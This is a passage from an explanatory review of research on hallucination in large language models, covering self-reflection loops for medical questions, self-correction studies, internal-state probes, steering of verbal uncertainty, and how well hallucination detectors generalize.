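A year later, Ji again led a paper, *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, in which Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to use this stored knowledge to answer medical questions without giving the models any reference text. They tested three general models (Vicuna, Alpaca-LoRA and ChatGPT) and two with extra medical training (MedAlpaca and Robin-medical) on five sets of questions: PubMedQA, MedQuAD, MEDIQA2019, LiveMedQA2017 and MASH-QA.

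Ji and colleagues began by asking the models the questions directly and sorting the faults in 250 answers. Some answers were false, such as one that denied that Noonan syndrome is inherited. Others were unrelated to the question, such as advice on vitamin C for smokers in reply to a question about repeat heart surgery in people in their eighties. The researchers count both kinds as hallucination. A third group was on topic but didn't answer the question. Despite its medical training, Robin-medical produced a list of multiple-choice options when asked who can get eczema, and the researchers left it out of the later tests.

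Ji and colleagues also looked up how often the key terms in 100 questions, usually names of diseases, appear in Google's collection of printed books. The terms were rarer in questions the models answered badly. They treat this only as a hint about causes, but it fits the later argument about facts that appear once in a model's training data.

Their remedy has three loops, each of which generates text, scores it and refines it if the score is too low:

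1. **Background knowledge.** The model writes down what it knows about the topic. The factuality score is based on how probable the words of that passage are after a prompt that asks for factual knowledge and gives examples. If the score is below a threshold, a new prompt reports the score and asks the model to make the passage more factual.
2. **The answer.** The model answers the question from this passage. CTRLEval, an automatic measure of consistency, compares the answer with the passage, and the model revises the answer if the two don't fit together well enough.
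3. **Fit to the question.** Another program measures how similar the answer is to the question in meaning. If the similarity is too low, the whole process starts again.

The main automatic measure, Med-NLI, scores an answer 1 if the reference text or reference answer entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if there is a contradiction. On PubMedQA, the loops raised Vicuna's average from 0.4684 to 0.6380 and ChatGPT's from 0.5850 to 0.6824. Scores for whole answers rose for all four remaining models on all five datasets, though sometimes by very little, as with Vicuna's rise from 0.8411 to 0.8503 on MedQuAD. CTRLEval scores mostly improved as well, but this is weaker evidence because the loops use CTRLEval to decide when an answer is good enough.

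Human judges found a much smaller improvement in factual accuracy. They marked 8.69% of the sentences in Vicuna's direct answers to PubMedQA questions as inconsistent with the facts, compared with 7.38% when it used the loops. These counts included claims the judges couldn't verify. ChatGPT's rate fell from 8.06% to 6.33%. The judges read only 50 Vicuna answers of each kind, so its 1.3-point drop could easily be chance.

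One likely reason for the gap is that Med-NLI also rewards relevance. An irrelevant answer should score 0 even if everything in it is true, and the loops reduced the share of Vicuna's answers that missed the point of the question from 6.04% to 2.00%. In one published example, Vicuna's direct answer to a question about injury and haemorrhagic shock is a letter that begins "Dear Nadine". With the loops, it discusses the question. But in another example, the loops corrected a factual error. Vicuna first wrote that the carbon dioxide in the breath of very premature babies may be a poor guide to the level in their blood. After the loops, it described the two measurements as correlated, which agrees with the reference answer.

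### What can a model correct by itself?

Self-checking can plausibly help when a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it the first time. It seems less likely to help with a fact the model never learned, because the revision would be another guess. The factuality score measures how probable a passage is according to a language model, so a common misconception could score well and a true but unusual finding could score badly. Ji and colleagues say their method is not ready for real use and should complement others, such as retrieval, in which the system looks up documents.

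They also tested which parts of the method mattered, using PubMedQA. When Vicuna wrote the background passage and then the answer, with no scoring or refining, it scored 0.4520, slightly worse than when it answered directly. With a general instruction to refine the text, it scored 0.4940. When they named the fault in the prompt but left out the numerical score, it scored 0.6320, close to the full method's 0.6380. Most of the gain on this measure therefore came from telling the model what was wrong.

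Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested a simpler form of self-checking on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model reasoned through a medical multiple-choice question and picked an answer. The researchers then prompted it to act as a critical reviewer and look for factual errors or flawed logic. If it found any, it revised its reasoning and answer, up to ten times.

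| Test | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273 questions) | GPT-4o | 87.80% | 88.80% |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 74.80% | 76.00% |
| HeadQA (244 questions) | GPT-4o | 91.39% | 90.57% |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o-mini | 79.10% | 79.10% |
| PubMedQA (500 questions) | GPT-4o | 70.80% | 69.00% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 71.60% | 69.60% |

These gains and losses are small. GPT-4o's loss on HeadQA amounts to two questions. More rounds of review didn't reliably help either, and on every test GPT-4o kept its first answer more than 85% of the time. About 29% of its first answers on PubMedQA were wrong, so accuracy can't fully explain why it kept so many there. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a model that has settled on an interpretation may use the review to justify it, much like confirmation bias in people.

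This doesn't refute the 2023 result, even though both studies used PubMedQA. Zhan and colleagues counted correct choices, so their measure didn't capture improvements in relevance or explanation. They also relied on the models to detect their own errors, whereas in the 2023 method, scores triggered each revision and the prompt named the fault, which accounted for most of the measured gain. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither shows how well the reasoning models of late 2026 check their own answers.

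The better evidence favours looking things up when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In the *HalluHard* tests, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

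## Can a model tell that it is about to hallucinate, and say so?

Looking things up takes time and refusing to answer loses some correct answers, so a system would ideally do either only when the model is likely to be wrong. Asking the model is a poor way to find out. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked Llama2-7B whether it could answer various queries accurately, and it tended to say yes whether or not it could. They had more success using its internal states, the numbers it computes in its layers while processing text.

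### Predicting a bad answer from the question

Ji and her colleagues recorded Llama2's state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the last token of each query, before the model began its answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier with three linear layers, to predict from those numbers whether the answer would be hallucinated. States from Llama2's deepest layers gave the best predictions.

The queries covered 15 types of task and came from more than 700 datasets, although 394 of these were for translation and 207 for question answering. The probe's accuracy averaged 84.32%. It was lower on dialogue (74.22%) and translation (76.90%), and reached 96.00% on number conversion. The probe took 0.05 seconds per query, while Llama2 took 3.37 seconds to generate an answer of up to 50 tokens. A system could therefore run the probe first and use the result to decide whether to search, decline or answer.

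In a separate test, a probe distinguished BBC headlines from 2020, which Llama2 had probably seen in training, from headlines published in 2024, after its release, with about 80% accuracy. Ji and colleagues matched the two sets for length and general meaning, but news from different years involves different people and events. The probe may have detected when the headlines were written rather than whether Llama2 had seen them. Repeating the test on a model whose training ended before 2020 would help check this. If the probe did equally well there, familiarity couldn't be the explanation.

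The labels are a bigger problem for the main result. No person judged the answers. The researchers used ROUGE-L, an entailment model and QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about the texts. They labelled an answer faithful if it passed the entailment test and scored above the median on the other two measures, and hallucinated if it failed all three tests. They left answers with mixed results unlabelled. Those are probably the harder cases, so 84.32% likely overstates how well the probe would do on everything users ask.

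The probe also transferred badly between tasks. When the researchers trained it on translation and tested it on question answering, its accuracy was 37.50%, worse than a coin toss. In the other direction, it was 65.10%. Transfer within question answering was better, at 73.32% on unseen datasets and 78.83% on the English part of *ANAH*.

This pattern suggests the probe partly recognises types of query. For instance, Llama2 presumably translates into some languages much worse than into others, so a probe could do well on translation just by identifying the language.

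### Is the signal self-knowledge?

Ji and colleagues describe their result as a form of self-awareness, but one of their tests complicates this. When they predicted Llama2's hallucinations from the states of a different model, Mistral-7B, accuracy fell only from 82.55% to 81.00% on question answering and from 76.90% to 73.14% on translation. Most of the signal was therefore available from a model that wasn't going to answer, perhaps because the same questions are hard for both models.

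*Grounding Probes* (2026) similarly reports that a probe can detect hallucinations in other models' text by reading the states of an "observer" model. The paper does not test the generating models' own states in the same way, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using an observer instead.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence, in *No Answer Needed*, that a model's states contain something specific to that model. They trained probes on trivia questions for six open models and compared them with classifiers given only the text of the question, in numerical form. On further trivia questions, the best text classifier was slightly ahead. On a new topic, the birth years of notable people, the probes beat both the text classifiers and the models' stated confidence by 10 to 22 points of AUROC. (AUROC measures how well a score separates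 right answers from wrong ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.) Models that answered "I don't know" without prompting also tended to do so on questions where the probe predicted failure.

However, the trivia probes were close to chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had more success by training probes on mathematics. Their probes tracked how hard human students had found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more closely than how often the model solved it (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the probes for the model's success predicted its failures better than the human difficulty ratings did.

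Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that reasoning weakens the signal. When they raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 78 to 64, though a non-linear probe still reached 76. One would expect some loss, since a model that reasons at length works out much of its answer after the probe is applied.

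### Uncertain answers in confident words

A probe's warning doesn't help users if the model still answers in a confident tone. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji and Lei Yu's 2025 paper with Meta, addresses this tone and distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty.

*Verbal uncertainty* is the doubt that the wording of an answer expresses. Suppose someone asks for the 29th largest city in England. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more verbally uncertain than "Bournemouth", because a listener would be less inclined to believe it. Formally,

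verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(*P* | *U*, *C*)

where *P* is the claim that Bournemouth is the 29th largest city, *U* is the answer, *C* is the question, and the probability is the listener's. In practice, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B score the wording.

*Semantic uncertainty* is how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of group *i*. If all ten answers name Bournemouth, the entropy is zero, even if the wording is hesitant. Ten equally likely cities would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Llama-3.1-8B reached that maximum when asked for the famous piece in the opera *The Tsar Sultan*. It gave ten different answers, including the correct one, "Flight of the Bumblebee".

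High semantic uncertainty with low verbal uncertainty is the worrying combination, because the model names one city without hedging but might name another if asked again. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty averaged only 0.34 across three sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA).

### A direction for doubt

Ji and colleagues found that they could control verbal uncertainty with a single direction in a model's internal states. They prompted the model to hedge when unsure, then collected the questions that drew the most hesitant and the most assertive answers. At each layer they averaged the states at the last token of the questions in each group, and took the difference:

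*d* = mean state (hesitant) − mean state (assertive)

*r* = *d* / ‖*d*‖

Dividing *d* by its length gives a unit vector *r*. As the model generated text, the researchers replaced each state *h* with *h* + α*r*. A positive α made answers more hesitant, and a negative α made them more assertive. This worked on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the effect was weaker on Qwen.

This is stronger evidence than the 2024 probe provides, because the researchers changed the states and observed the effect. A direction extracted from TriviaQA also worked on the other two question sets. A possible objection is that language models both selected the examples and scored the results. To address it, the researchers extracted the direction again by comparing answers with stock phrases such as "Your guess is as good as mine", and the new direction had a similar effect.

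### Does the mismatch reveal hallucinations?

The researchers next trained a simple classifier to detect hallucinations from both uncertainties. The table compares its AUROC with that of semantic uncertainty alone. The last column shows the share of questions each model refused in the paper's later experiment, before any intervention.

| Model | Questions | Semantic only | Both | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
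| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 79.21 | 79.71 | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 65.29 | 66.02 | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 71.16 | 75.66 | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 71.51 | 72.99 | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open | 64.47 | 68.96 | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 66.03 | 73.82 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 72.18 | 74.71 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Open | 56.74 | 62.36 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 53.44 | 75.43 | 37.1% |

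AUROC rose in every row, but on TriviaQA with Llama the gain was half a point, and accuracy actually slipped from 81.1% to 80.8%.

For each model, the gain is larger where refusals are more common. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from recognising refusals, which is easy, and not from catching overconfident mistakes. For example, Llama declined all ten times when asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, so its semantic uncertainty was zero, the same as for a consistent answer. The wording of a response distinguishes a refusal from an answer, and the researchers count refusals as non-hallucinations. For Qwen on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone (75.66) did slightly better than the combination.

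Sampling ten answers to every question also takes a lot of compute. When probes estimated both uncertainties from the question alone, Llama's AUROC fell from 79.71 to 73.53 on TriviaQA and from 66.02 to 57.15 on NQ-Open.

### What does calibration cost?

To reduce confident hallucinations, Ji and colleagues add the direction when their detector flags an answer. They set α to the semantic uncertainty (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) minus the verbal uncertainty, with a floor of zero and a cap. The more an answer's wording understates the model's uncertainty, the harder the method pushes towards doubt. These are the averages over the three question sets, before and after:

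| Model | Wrong and confident | All wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

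Llama-3.1-8B refused an extra 8.8% of questions. On balance, 6.7 points of these refusals replaced wrong answers and 2.1 replaced right ones. Refusing the same number of answered questions at random would have removed about 3.5 points of wrong answers and 5.3 of right ones, so the method targets wrong answers fairly well. Another 3.4% of answers were still wrong but now hedged.

Ignoring any benefit from the hedging, this trade is worth making if a wrong answer does more than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good. For the larger Llama, the threshold is a little under a half. Most medical or legal uses would easily meet it, but a brainstorming tool might not. The harm from losing a correct answer also depends on what happens after the refusal. A refusal that triggers a web search may delay the user by only a few seconds, but a user with nowhere else to look won't get the answer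 at all. A hedge is also most useful to someone who can check the claim.

The model withholds some correct answers unnecessarily. Its sampled answers may agree on the main point but add different details, which raises the measured semantic uncertainty and can cause the model to refuse.

The researchers also tried pushing the states in a random direction with the same strength. On NQ-Open, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of confident hallucinations from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real direction cut it to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, the random direction cut the rate from 23.3% to 20.1% and the real one cut it to 19.0%, so about three-quarters of that improvement didn't depend on the direction. The version with probes, which needs less compute, cut the TriviaQA rate only to 22.3%.

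All these tests used answers no longer than a sentence. The method also doesn't correct the model's wrong answers.

### Errors without any doubt

Calibration can't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama-3.1-8B kept dividing three by a half and answering 6. Its semantic uncertainty was zero, so calibrated wording would still have sounded certain.

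*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on which Ji is a middle author, calls high-confidence errors "delusions". The paper estimates a model's confidence from the probability of its answer, from its consistency across samples, or by asking it. A wrong answer is a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds the model's average confidence in its correct answers on the same dataset.

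The share of errors that count as delusions depends heavily on the measure. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it was 20.1% by consistency and up to 69.1% by stated confidence. For Mistral-7B, stated confidence put about 92% of errors above the threshold, probably because the model states high confidence in almost every answer, right or wrong. The consistency figures are easier to interpret. By that measure, 53.2% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors were delusions. It made fewer errors than the 8B model, but delusions were a larger share of all its answers, 9.2% compared with 5.8%. By answer probability, the larger model's share was lower, at 5.6% compared with 7.3%.

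Delusions were also harder to remove than other errors. Models were less likely to decline the questions that produced them, even after being trained to reply "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong. When prompted to reflect, models were also more likely to insist on a delusion than on another wrong answer, which further limits the self-reflection methods described earlier.

Giving the model outside information worked better. With 20 retrieved passages per question, Llama-3.1-8B's delusions fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of answers, and its correct answers rose from 69.3% to 88.2%. Xu and colleagues also tried keeping an answer only if other models agreed with it, which is in effect another way of refusing. Requiring all three other models to agree cut delusions to 1.2%, but only 31.1% of questions then received a correct answer.

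They traced part of the problem to training data. In experiments with questions about fictional entities, adding wrong answers to the data produced more delusions when those answers repeated the same error than when they varied. A widely repeated misconception could plausibly have the same effect, and a model that has learned one will look as certain as if it had learned a fact.

### How well do these signals generalize?

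The May 2026 study *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tested 46 ways to estimate uncertainty on four tasks, using three models that were already old: Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models. On PreciseWikiQA, a set of short factual questions from *HalluLens*, every family of methods did better than chance on average. Most families were close to chance on RAGTruth, where people had marked the parts of answers that a supplied text didn't support.

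A method's rank on one task also did little to predict its rank on another. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.09 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the best predictor of hallucination was the length of the answer rather than any uncertainty estimate (AUROC 75). The hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of answers and 85% in the longest fifth.

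Detectors that read internal states can rely on similar shortcuts. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested several on RAGTruth. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its reports from data but only 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every report and nothing else had an AUROC of 71, compared with 75 for the best published detector they compared it with. Detectors trained on RAGTruth performed close to chance on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

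Results are more encouraging for narrower kinds of error. *HACK* (2025) studies cases where a model hallucinates even though it has the relevant knowledge. Probes tested in a prompt setting they weren't trained on performed within 5% of probes trained on that setting. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend narrower targets, such as checking whether a model recognises the person or thing named in a question.
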